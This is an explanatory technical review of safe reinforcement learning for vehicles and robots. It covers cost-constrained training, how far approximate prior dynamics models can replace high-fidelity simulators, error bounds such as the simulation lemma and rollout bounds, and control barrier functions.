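# Safe reinforcement learning with prior models: how far they can replace high-fidelity simulators

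## Prior models, simulators and what "safe" means in training

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions and observing what follows. After each action the program receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that maps what the system observes to an action, to increase the total reward. This takes a lot of trial and error. *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (Remonda, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a policy that could outrun the best human drivers in the racing game Gran Turismo was trained on 45,000 hours of driving.

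Crashes during training are harmless in a game but not on a road or in a factory. Engineers therefore usually train the policy in a simulator before moving it to the target system, meaning the real vehicle, robot or plant where it will work. A high-fidelity simulator, one meant to reproduce the target system closely, is usually slow to run and expensive to build. A prior model is a cruder description of how the system moves, known to be approximate and available before training on the target system. Such a model often exists already, as textbook equations or a model fitted to old data. Whether it can replace the simulator depends on what the simulator was used for and on what "safe" means.

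### Reward, cost and the cost limit

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning starts from the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formal problem that Altman set out in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states (where the car is, how fast it moves), actions, rewards, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost, a number charged for unsafe events and kept apart from the reward. In the notation of Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, a policy $\pi$ then has two scores,

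$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma_c^t c_t\Big],$$

and the task is to make $J(\pi)$ as large as possible while $J_C(\pi)\le\ell$.

Here $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random in the run. The discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$ are at least 0 and less than 1, and they reduce the weight of later rewards and costs. With $\gamma_c=0.99$, a collision a hundred steps away counts 0.37 times as much as one now. The cost limit $\ell$ is the highest expected cost the policy may incur. Suppose a collision has cost 1 and ends the run, and everything else has cost 0. If we ignore discounting, $J_C$ is then the probability of a collision. Setting $\ell=0.01$ allows one run in a hundred to end in a collision, so a policy that crashes in one run out of two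 hundred counts as safe under this definition.

Many driving studies subtract points from the reward for dangerous driving, according to *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues object that a policy which maximises a weighted sum of speed, comfort and safety need not maximise the safety part, so violations persist. A cost limit is also easier to set deliberately than a penalty weight, and they compute theirs from the user's risk preference and the traffic density. The usual solution method still weights cost against reward. It maximises reward minus a multiplier times cost, and raises the multiplier as long as the policy exceeds the limit. Li and colleagues warn that these alternating updates can oscillate if the learning rates are poorly chosen, and that they require a lot of computation in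 large state spaces.

### During learning, at the end, and at every step

The inequality $J_C(\pi)\le\ell$ constrains one policy, but training produces thousands of them. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of the field as maximising reward while satisfying the constraints "during training and deployment". Many algorithms satisfy them only at deployment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) points out that some CMDP solvers reach a nearly feasible policy after enough trials but violate the constraints during those trials. These violations are acceptable in a simulator, but on the target system each one is an accident.

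Requiring a safe final policy is different from requiring few violations while learning on the target system. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use a strict form of the learning-time requirement, in which the policy used in every episode must keep its expected cost within the budget under the true dynamics. The policy may perform poorly during learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) describes a softer version, in which the training budget may include some unsafe runs.

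Both of these can rest on averages, so neither covers the further requirement of safety at every step. A policy that incurs a cost of 0.1 in every run, say by brushing a kerb, has the same expected cost as one that incurs nothing in ninety-nine runs and 10 in the hundredth. Ruling out the second policy requires a constraint on each step instead of on the average. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) calls these state-wise and trajectory-wise constraints, respectively.

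*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write the safety constraint. The loosest formulations limit the expected total cost or the expected number of visits to unsafe states. Others limit the probability of entering an unsafe state, or the expected cost at each step. The strictest require, with probability 1, that the total cost or the cost at every step stay under a threshold, which may change over time, as a speed limit does along a road.

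Some of these definitions imply others. Without discounting, the chance that a run contains any unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number to 0.01 also limits that chance to 1%. This doesn't hold with discounting, because an unsafe step late in the run adds little to the sum but does just as much damage.

A simulator removes only one of the three demands, the one about violations during learning, and that demand applies in full when there is no simulator. Knowledge of the dynamics matters most for the step-by-step demand, because avoiding a bad action every time, including the first, requires some prediction of what the action would do.

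### What a simulator supplies

A driving or robot simulator does five jobs at once, and it helps to take them apart:

- It computes the dynamics: how the vehicle or robot itself moves in response to steering, throttle or motor commands.
- It produces sensor data, such as camera images and lidar (laser ranging) returns. It also supplies exact labels for them, which *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) counts among its main uses: boxes, depths and trajectories for every object in view.
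- It fills the world with scenes and other agents: road layouts, weather, parked cars, traffic that follows programmable rules.
- It makes failures harmless, and cheap as well. Tangri and Calliess give these as the two reasons for training in simulation at all.
- It offers a place to test. Runs are repeatable, which Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, consider impossible on real robots, and dangerous situations come up as often as the tester likes.

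A prior dynamics model does only the first job. It can also be run as a small simulator, where failures hurt nobody, but the scenes, including any objects to collide with, have to come from elsewhere. A model that doesn't simulate a camera also can't reproduce a crash that happens because the camera missed a pedestrian.

"Fidelity" is hard to use as a single number because a simulator can be accurate in some respects and not in others. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the accuracy with which a model represents *selected* properties of its reference system. The paper splits a driving test into six components: the scenario, the other actors, perception, localization (the estimate of the vehicle's own position), actuation, and the control computer with its software. Each can be real or simulated, so a real car can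 drive among virtual traffic. *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that a scene that looks good enough from any angle may still lack geometry accurate enough for collision checks. *Simulation to Reality* (2025) contrasts SUMO, which models the movement of traffic but little of the vehicle's surroundings, with CARLA, which renders what the vehicle's sensors would pick up.

The literature is large but offers limited evidence on which component matters. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped, only 61 reported metrics from more than one of these families: sensor correspondence, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. They add that even those 61 studies do not establish that a particular discrepancy caused a particular test verdict.

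Tangri and Calliess define the simulator as a CMDP that differs from the real one only in its transition rule and starting states. The transition rule covers everything that changes between one step and the next, not just vehicle physics. If the state includes the car in the next lane, a wrong guess about how its driver will behave is also a "dynamics error", so a theorem about dynamics error covers much more than the errors a better tyre model would fix.

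### Vehicle models, from two lengths to a physics engine

Driving has a well-worn ladder of dynamics models, and most of the experiments on fidelity compare two of its rungs.

At the bottom is the kinematic bicycle. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. In the form that Polack, Altché and colleagues (2018) use in *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture*, the position $(X,Y)$ and the heading $\psi$ change as

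$$\dot X=V\cos(\psi+\beta),\quad \dot Y=V\sin(\psi+\beta),\quad \dot\psi=\frac{V}{l_r}\sin\beta,\quad \beta=\arctan\!\Big(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta\Big),$$

where $V$ is the speed, $\delta$ the steering angle, $\beta$ the angle between the heading and the actual direction of travel, and $l_f$ and $l_r$ the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. Those two lengths are the only parameters. The model contains no mass, no forces and no friction, so the car in it can never skid.

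Polack and colleagues studied how far the kinematic model can be trusted. For a curve of a given radius, the model gives the same steering angle at any speed. They compared this angle with the one that a much more detailed model, with nine degrees of freedom, needed for the same curve at different speeds. They concluded that lateral acceleration should stay below $0.5\mu g$, where $\mu$ is the road's friction coefficient and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. In a curve of radius $R$, this means keeping the speed below $\sqrt{0.5\mu gR}$. For a radius of 50 metres, the limit is about 56 km/h on dry asphalt (roughly $\mu=1$) and about 31 km/h on packed snow (roughly $\mu=0.3$). However, the bound rests on agreement with another model, which itself leaves out the low-level dynamics of the engine and brakes.

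The dynamic bicycle model keeps the two merged wheels and adds mass, rotational inertia and tyre forces. Engineers often calculate these forces with the Pacejka formula, an empirical curve that relates a tyre's sideways force to its slip angle. The slip angle is the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. As it increases, the force rises to a peak and then falls, at which point the car starts to drift. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) describes how the force on snow starts to fall at a smaller angle and drops more steeply. The kinematic bicycle model leaves out tyre forces, so it cannot represent this drop.

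*BayesRace* (2020) calls the dynamic model "painful to tune" because identifying its tyre, drivetrain and friction parameters takes several tests. The dynamic model also takes more computation than the kinematic one, but *ZipMPC* (2025) notes that the kinematic model has proved useful mainly at low to medium speeds. A common shortcut is to replace the tyre curve with a straight line, which removes the peak. *Model Validity in Observers* (2025) reports that this linear version was trusted up to a lateral acceleration of $0.4g$ in one earlier work and only up to $0.2g$ in another.

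The ladder does not strictly rank models by accuracy, either. Polack and colleagues cite a comparison in which a controller built on the kinematic bicycle model did better in most cases than one built on the linear-tyre dynamic bicycle model, except at high speed. Even a well-calibrated dynamic bicycle model has only two wheels, so it leaves out the shift of weight from the inner to the outer tyres in a bend.

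A learned model, usually a neural network fitted to recorded motion, is hard to place on any such scale. It can capture effects that nobody has written an equation for, but it has to extrapolate in situations the recordings don't cover. Its errors also compound over a rollout, a sequence of predictions in which each starts from the one before. According to Remonda and colleagues, this limits such models to short rollouts in practice.

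The most detailed simulators are full physics engines, which model rigid bodies and contacts. BeamNG.tech also models how a vehicle's body deforms. Aljalbout and colleagues list effects that such engines still leave out, including battery voltage that sags under load, delayed motor response, play in the gears, wear, heat, and filters in the manufacturer's firmware that outsiders cannot access. For a full-size race car, Remonda and colleagues name actuator latency, engine dynamics, changing weather and tyre variation among the effects that remain difficult to reproduce.

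### What it means to drop the simulator, and why anyone would

A team can train a policy on a prior model and data from the target system, and use a detailed simulator only to test the policy before release. Polack and colleagues took this approach in classical control, planning with the kinematic bicycle model and testing the planner on the nine-degree-of-freedom model. Keeping the simulator out of training saves computing time because training usually takes far more steps than testing, but the team still has to build the simulator.

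Tangri and Calliess do the reverse. They train each new policy in a simulator, then use data that an already safe policy has recorded on the target system to decide whether to release it. The guarantee does not depend on the simulator's accuracy, although the decision needs more data if the simulator is inaccurate. The method requires a safe policy already in operation, and a team using it may also lose some of the formal standing that a certified platform provides. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026), for example, lists the dSPACE platform as certified to ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles.

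A project saves the whole cost of building a simulator only if it does without one in both training and testing. Rare and dangerous scenes then have to come from somewhere else, and driving on real roads produces them slowly. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres to show by road testing alone that an automated car is no more lethal than a human driver.

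High-fidelity simulators take effort to build, but how much is poorly quantified. *Simulation to Reality* calls the effort "significant" and says that complex models are expensive to maintain, but that a bicycle model is enough for some experiments.

Speed is a weaker reason to replace heavy simulators than it first appears. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran the same driving scenarios in heavy and light simulators. In its emergency-braking scenario, the heavy version used lidar and rigid-body physics, while the light one used perfect knowledge of the obstacles and a kinematic bicycle model. The light version was 1.8 times faster there and 4 times faster in a highway scenario with different software. The gain was presumably limited because the full driving software has to run either way. The trade-off was that a scenario might change from safe to unsafe or back. Because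 sensing and dynamics changed together, a changed verdict can't be traced to one or the other. Heavy simulators in robotics have also become fast, and Aljalbout and colleagues describe some that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

The remaining argument is that a gap persists however much one spends. Li and colleagues expect this gap, and the difficulty of building good simulators, to push more training into the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two gaps that the phrase "sim-to-real gap" often conflates. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments. Its dynamics part is the average discrepancy between simulated and real next states, over the states and actions that occur in reality. The performance gap is the absolute difference between a particular policy $\pi$'s expected return in simulation and in reality, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$.

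They argue that eliminating the reality gap is impossible but also unnecessary, because a policy that tolerates the differences between simulation and reality can still transfer. They also warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors, and that such a policy may be dangerous on the real robot even if those errors are small on average.

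## How an error in the model becomes an error in the predicted danger

A policy that meets its cost limit on a prior model will usually have a different cost on the target system, because the model is slightly wrong at every step and each error changes the starting state of the next. Two bounds limit how much the predicted and true costs can differ. The simulation lemma measures the model's error as a difference in probabilities, and the rollout bound measures it as a distance, for instance in metres. The rollout bound is far more useful for vehicles and robots, but the lemma shows more clearly where the danger comes from.

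### The simulation lemma

Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the true probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ the probability that the model assigns. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of their differences,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}\big|P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big|.$$

The total variation distance between the model's distribution over next states and the true one is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If the distance is 0.001 and the model gives a skid in the next step zero probability, the true chance of a skid in that step is at most one in a thousand.

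Suppose the distance is at most $\epsilon$ for every state and action, and the cost of each step is between 0 and $c_{\max}$. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Lobel and Parr (2024) credit the original result to Kearns and Singh. The derivation here adapts the proof for rewards in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026).

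Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted cost from state $s$ onwards when policy $\pi$ runs on the target system, and $\hat V(s)$ the same quantity on the model. Each equals the cost now plus $\gamma$ times the expected cost from the next state onwards. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the cost now. Adding and subtracting the average of $\hat V$ under the true dynamics then gives

$$V(s)-\hat V(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V(s')-\hat V(s')\big]+\gamma\,e(s,a)\Big],$$

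$$e(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)\hat V(s').$$

The term $e(s,a)$ is the mistake made in one step, expressed as cost. It is positive when the true next state is, on average, more dangerous than the predicted one. The other term is the original difference again, one step later. Substituting the equation into itself over and over leaves only the one-step mistakes:

$$J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t e(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

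Up to here everything is exact. Now $\hat V$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so a single mistake is worth at most $\epsilon\,c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The discounted sum over all steps adds another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the result is

$$\big|J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The error in predicted cost can grow with the square of the effective horizon, which is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, because the model can go wrong at every step and one wrong step can change the cost of every step after it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this the "horizon-squared compounding error" and attributes it mainly to fitting unconstrained models to a prediction loss.

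With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$, the discounted cost of a run cannot exceed 100. A model with $\epsilon=0.001$ may then mispredict this cost by 9.9. To get the error below 1, $\epsilon$ has to be about 0.0001. Checking this from data would be hard, because ruling out a missed event of that probability with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 observations without the event for each action in each state.

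The lemma is not wildly pessimistic about the systems it covers. Lobel and Parr derive the smallest bound that holds for all of them, which in the present notation is

$$c_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}\right),$$

or 9.0 instead of 9.9 in the example. The difference grows with the error. At $\epsilon=0.02$ the older formula gives 198, which is more than the largest possible cost, and the tight one gives 66. They also construct a case that reaches the tight bound. Restated for driving, it's a model in which a car on the road stays on the road for ever, while the real car has a 0.001 chance per step of landing in a ditch, where it pays a cost of 1 at every later step. The predicted cost is 0 and the true cost is 9.0.

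The result depends heavily on the cost assigned to the ditch. In the earlier example, a collision cost 1 and ended the run, so $\hat V$ can't exceed 1. The same derivation then gives $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.099 for $\epsilon=0.001$, almost ten times that example's cost limit of 0.01. Keeping the error in predicted cost within the limit again requires an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0001.

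### Why the lemma is empty for a bicycle model

The kinematic bicycle model is deterministic, so it puts all the probability on one next position. If the real car ends up a millimetre away, the two distributions do not overlap and their total variation distance is 1, the same as if the car had ended up ten metres away. With $\epsilon=1$, the lemma bounds the error at 9,900 for a cost that cannot exceed 100, and the tight version bounds it at 99.

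A little randomness doesn't help much. If the next position has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, a distance of 0.001 between the predicted and true distributions requires the model to predict the average position to within about 0.025 mm.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses a similar example to argue for a different measure, the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into another. For two deterministic predictions, it is the distance between the two points. In the paper's example, each step in the environment randomly adds or subtracts a number $c_1$, and the model uses $c_2$ instead. The Wasserstein distance is then $|c_1-c_2|$, while the total variation distance is 1 whenever the possible outcomes don't overlap, however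 close $c_1$ and $c_2$ are.

### The rollout bound

From here on, let $\epsilon$ be the greatest possible distance between the model's predicted next state and the true one. Let $L$ be the most by which one step can multiply an existing error, so two states that start a distance $d$ apart are at most $Ld$ apart after the step. The step is "closed-loop", meaning that it includes the policy's reaction to the state it observes.

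Start the model and the target system in the same state and let $d_k$ be the distance between them after $k$ steps. The next step stretches the old error and adds a new one, so $d_{k+1}\le L\,d_k+\epsilon$. Starting from $d_0=0$, this gives

$$d_k\le\epsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{k-1})=\epsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}\qquad(L\ne1).$$

With a one-step error of 1 cm, the worst cases are as follows:

| Stretch factor $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
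|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.1 m | never above 0.1 m |
| 1.0 | 0.1 m | 0.5 m | grows steadily |
| 1.1 | 0.16 m | 11.6 m | grows exponentially |

The same model is accurate enough to drive past a parked car in the first row and far too inaccurate after 50 steps in the last, often only because the policy is different. Suppose a vehicle's sideways offset grows by a factor of 1.1 per step if nobody corrects the steering. A policy that steers back by 0.2 times the offset reduces this factor to $1.1-0.2=0.9$. Errors in the predicted offset then shrink from step to step instead of building up, even though the vehicle model is no more accurate.

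Asadi and colleagues also prove the bound for random dynamics, using the Wasserstein distance, and show that it is tight when the dynamics are deterministic and linear. Their theorem concerns a fixed sequence of actions, but treating the policy as part of the dynamics gives the closed-loop version. $L$ can be the stretch factor of the model or of the target system, whichever is smaller. An engineer can calculate the model's factor without using the real machine. But the one-step error has to stay below $\epsilon$ in every state, including those that the target system reaches and the model doesn't.

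The stretch factor is also a worst case over states, and obstacles raise it sharply. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a grid with walls, where $L$ is 2. If two robots in neighbouring cells try to move apart and a wall blocks one of them, the distance between them doubles. Legged robots face a similar problem whenever a foot touches the ground slightly earlier or later than predicted.

Errors can accumulate differently for different variables of the same system. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) compared an inventory simulator with the records of a year-long trial on about 20,000 products. They ran the simulator both with weekly resets to the recorded state and without resets. Without resets, the agreement for incoming deliveries fell from an $R^2$ of 0.47 to 0.12 (1 would be perfect), while the agreement for stock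 levels rose from 0.81 to 0.87. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to accumulating random variation. Feedback may explain why the agreement for stock levels did not fall too, since an ordering policy buys less when there is plenty in stock. The simulator also replayed the real demand, which would have kept it close to the record.

### From distance to cost

An error in metres still has to become an error in cost. If the cost changes by at most $K_c$ per metre, a second theorem by Asadi and colleagues limits the error in the discounted cost to

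$$\frac{\gamma K_c\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)},$$

provided that $\gamma L<1$. Take a cost that rises by 1 for every metre a car strays over a line, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a one-step error of 1 cm. The bound is 9.1 for $L=0.9$ and 99 for $L=1$. For $L=1.1$ there is no finite bound. The 9.1 is still large because the worst case assumes an error of nearly 0.1 m, always in the unfavourable direction, over the whole horizon.

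*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a bound of the same form for deterministic dynamics, with a stretch factor for the policy and model combined. The bound also has a factor that grows with how abruptly the policy's actions change with the state, so a smooth policy can be used with a less accurate model than a jerky one.

This analysis does not apply directly to a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact, because such a cost has no finite $K_c$. The usual solution is to require a safety margin in the model. If the dynamics are deterministic, $L=0.9$ and the one-step error is 1 cm, then a policy that keeps at least 10 cm of extra clearance in the model will not touch anything in the target system at any step. A margin can therefore meet the requirement that every step be safe, which a bound on expected cost cannot.

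Shortening the horizon also helps. With $\gamma=0.9$ instead of 0.99, the simulation lemma's 9.9 becomes 0.09. In the table, restarting the model from the measured state every ten steps limits the error to 0.16 m even for $L=1.1$, which is one reason constraints based on a prior model often use short rollouts. But a short rollout can miss danger further ahead. A car doing 100 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 48 m to stop. If a wall is 45 m ahead, a crash is already unavoidable, but a one-second rollout shows no collision. The horizon has to be long enough for the system to reach a state in which it can stay safely.

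Frequent measurements and a policy that corrects deviations reduce the accuracy a prior model needs, while unstable dynamics and long predictions without correction increase it.

### Only some of the errors matter

A worst-case bound can serve as a safety margin. If the bound is $b$ and the cost limit is $\ell$, it's enough to train the policy on the model with a limit of $\ell-b$. With $\ell=1$ and $b=9.9$, that limit is $-8.9$, which no policy can meet because costs can't be negative.

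Other papers express the same trade-off with different quantities. Tangri and Calliess show that a policy's guaranteed margin below the cost limit on the target system shrinks as the sim-to-real gap grows or the margin in simulation gets smaller. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026), the policy receives a vector, estimated from real data, that encodes which environment it is in. The policy's true cost exceeds the limit by at most a constant times the average error of that vector. More real data reduce the error, but the constant contains the dependence on the horizon that is explicit in the simulation lemma.

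In practice, a model can be much worse than these margins suggest, for two reasons visible in the exact formula for $J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)$.

One is that the formula averages over the states that the policy visits. An error elsewhere has no weight, however large. The kinematic bicycle is badly wrong about skidding, but a parking policy that never comes near the limits of grip never meets this error. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove a version for distances. For a single model it reads

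$$J_C(\pi)\le\hat J_C(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi,\hat P}\Big[W\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $L_C$ is the steepest rate at which the true expected cost changes with the state.

The expectation here is over the states that the policy visits on the model, which anyone can sample before deployment, but $L_C$ and $W$ depend on the target system and are unknown. In the formula from Dann and colleagues, the cost function $\hat V$ comes from the model, but the expectation is over the states visited on the target system. Neither formula can therefore be computed entirely in advance.

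The other reason is the sign. An error that makes the predicted cost too high leads to a slow or timid policy, which is a loss of reward and not an accident. For safety it's enough to count the mistakes that understate the cost:

$$J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)\le\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\max\big(e(s_t,a_t),0\big)\Big].$$

The same parameter value can make a policy cautious in one situation and reckless in another, so one cannot just choose cautious parameters. A model that makes the brakes too weak overstates the distance the policy's own car needs to stop, so the policy brakes early. If the model gives the car in front the same weak brakes, the policy will follow it too closely.

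### Training looks for the errors that matter

The argument so far concerns one fixed policy. Training, however, selects a policy that performs well in the model, and Aljalbout and colleagues warn that this policy may be exploiting the model's errors. Dann and colleagues give the example of a model that is 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial transition, which the policy then learns to reach repeatedly.

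The simulation lemma covers this case because its $\epsilon$ limits the error in every state. Any policy that meets the limit $\ell$ on the model has a true cost of at most $\ell$ plus the lemma's bound. The loss in performance can be twice the bound, as Lobel and Parr show for problems without a cost limit, because the model can underestimate the return of the best policy and overestimate that of the policy that training picks. Limiting the average error over visited states does not give the same guarantee unless those states include the ones the final policy visits, which nobody knows when the model is built.

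Dann and colleagues measure this gap with a coverage constant $\kappa$, the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often that pair appears in the data. The error in the predicted return is at most proportional to $\kappa$ times the model's average error on the data. If fast cornering makes up 0.1% of the recorded driving and 5% of what the new policy does, $\kappa$ is at least 50. If the policy skids and the recordings contain no skids, $\kappa$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

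They also tested a way to make a model more accurate in difficult situations, those with abrupt dynamics such as ground contact or joints hitting their stops. The initial data from five simulated control tasks contained few of these situations. An ordinary model was fitted to these data alone. For a second model, a separate network located the largest errors and the method collected more data there. The second model's error in the difficult situations was lower by a factor of 1.55 to 2.2. In the pendulum task, its error in the difficult region fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but its average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. Someone choosing a pendulum model by average error would therefore have picked the one that was less accurate in the difficult region. However, the ordinary model never received the additional data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data and how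 much from the training method.

In a further test on four tasks, each method learned a model from a million steps on the target system, which was itself a simulation. A new policy then trained on that model alone. The policies came close to the best possible reward in all four tasks with the error-seeking method, but failed in three with the ordinary method. Because both methods had the same amount of data this time, the result is stronger evidence that it matters where a model is accurate. However, the tests measured reward and had no safety constraint. The error-seeking method also deliberately steers the target system into situations where the model is wrong, which on a real vehicle could cause the accidents the model is supposed to prevent.

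Wang and colleagues found some evidence for this in a working inventory system. They ran a new ordering policy in their simulator for all products, including those that had actually kept the old policy. The simulated figures matched the records better for products that had used the new policy. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because part of the mismatch for the other products comes from comparing two different policies and not from the simulator. They still conclude that a simulator has to be assessed under the policy it will be used for.

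### What a model should match

If fidelity depends on the policy, "accurate" can mean several things. Dann and colleagues distinguish four, from the most demanding to the least:

- **Whole trajectories.** For every policy, the model produces the same distribution of state and action sequences as the target system. This is the ideal of a "digital twin". It guarantees the right value for any reward or cost one might think of later, but it is out of reach for large or continuous state spaces.
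- **Single steps where it counts.** The next-state predictions are right for the states and actions that relevant policies visit. Predictions for other states may be arbitrary.
- **The value of each policy.** The expected total reward of every policy in some class is nearly the same on the model as on the target system, even if the predicted states look different.
- **The optimal value.** Only the best achievable total has to agree.

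They illustrate the difference between the first and the third with a room where a television shows static. A model that omits the static reproduces trajectories poorly, but it perfectly predicts the value of a policy for any task that doesn't involve the television. Learning to predict the static would waste the model's limited capacity.

Matching the optimal value is not enough to transfer a policy, because two systems can have the same optimal value and entirely different good policies. Matching the lowest achievable cost is not enough either. A parked car has no collisions in any reasonable model, so the lowest achievable cost is 0 in all of them, however badly they predict the cost of driving.

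Dann and colleagues recommend a compromise based on the second notion, in which one-step errors are weighted by how often relevant policies visit a state and how much the error affects the value. Two changes seem necessary for safe training. First, the model has to be right about cost as well as reward, and the two may depend on different details. Pedestrians on the pavement, for example, don't affect a lap time but greatly affect the danger. Second, the model may overestimate cost, but for every policy that training might return, it should not underestimate the true cost by more than the margin.

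### When the model leaves out part of the state

Everything above assumes that the model and the target system have the same state variables, but simple models often have fewer. Deng, Li and Hanna (2026), in *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States*, call such models abstract simulators and assume a known mapping $\phi$ that turns each full state of the target system into a simulator state, for instance by dropping some variables.

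One example is the NAO, a small humanoid robot. A simulator that treats it as a moving point has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. The robot itself has thirty, including the positions of its joints. A robot standing firmly and one tottering after a sharp turn can have the same position and velocity but need different actions. A kinematic bicycle model of a car has the same defect, because a sliding car and one that is gripping the road can have the same position, heading and speed.

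Dropping variables breaks the Markov property, the assumption that the present state and action are all one needs to predict the next state. In terms of the abstract states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$,

$$\Pr(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)\ne\Pr(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i,s_{i-1},a_{i-1}).$$

What the target system does next from an abstract state then depends on how it got there, so there is no single true distribution $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ against which to compare the model, as the simulation lemma requires. One can average over the possible histories, but this average depends on the policy. A car driven aggressively will be sliding more often at a given position and speed than one driven calmly. A model fitted to calm driving is therefore wrong for an aggressive policy even in abstract states that the data cover perfectly, and more data from calm driving won't correct it.

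Deng and colleagues conclude that both the policy and any correction of the simulator need the history of states and actions as input. In their method, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, condenses this history into a vector. The vector helps correct the simulator's next state and is also the input to the policy. In a maze example, they transferred policies from a moving point to a simulated four-legged robot. Without correction, the policy took corners as tightly as a point can, and the robot hit the wall. Policies trained on a simulator with history-based corrections kept a safer distance.

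A history helps only if the missing variable has measurably affected it. For example, recent steering and motion can show that a car is already sliding. They show little about the road's grip if the car has been going straight at constant speed, because a car moves in nearly the same way on dry asphalt and ice until it brakes or turns.

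## Using a prior model to constrain learning and block unsafe actions

To rule out a dangerous action, a model only has to predict the next few steps, whereas to predict a policy's total cost it has to stay accurate over the whole run. By the rollout bound, the model's errors have little time to grow in a few steps. Researchers usually rule out dangerous actions with a tool from control theory, which they have used to restrict how a policy may change during training and to correct single actions while the system runs.

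### The control barrier function

Let $h(s)$ be a number that is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. For a car that has to stay 2 m away from an obstacle, $h$ could be 2 minus the distance in metres. A plain safety constraint requires $h\le0$ in the next state. A control barrier function also limits how quickly the system may approach the boundary:

$$h(s_{t+1})\le(1-\alpha)\,h(s_t),\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

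At 12 m from the obstacle, $h=-10$, so the car has a margin of 10 m. With $\alpha=0.3$, at least 7 m of that margin must remain after one step and 4.9 m after two. The margin can go on shrinking but never reaches zero. A smaller $\alpha$ is more cautious, and $\alpha=1$ gives back the plain constraint. If the car is already too close, $h$ is positive, and the same inequality requires the violation to shrink by 30% per step. (Some of the papers below use the opposite sign for $h$. Here negative always means safe.)

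If every safe state has an action that satisfies the inequality, and the policy always picks such an action, the system never leaves the safe set and so meets the requirement of safety at every step.

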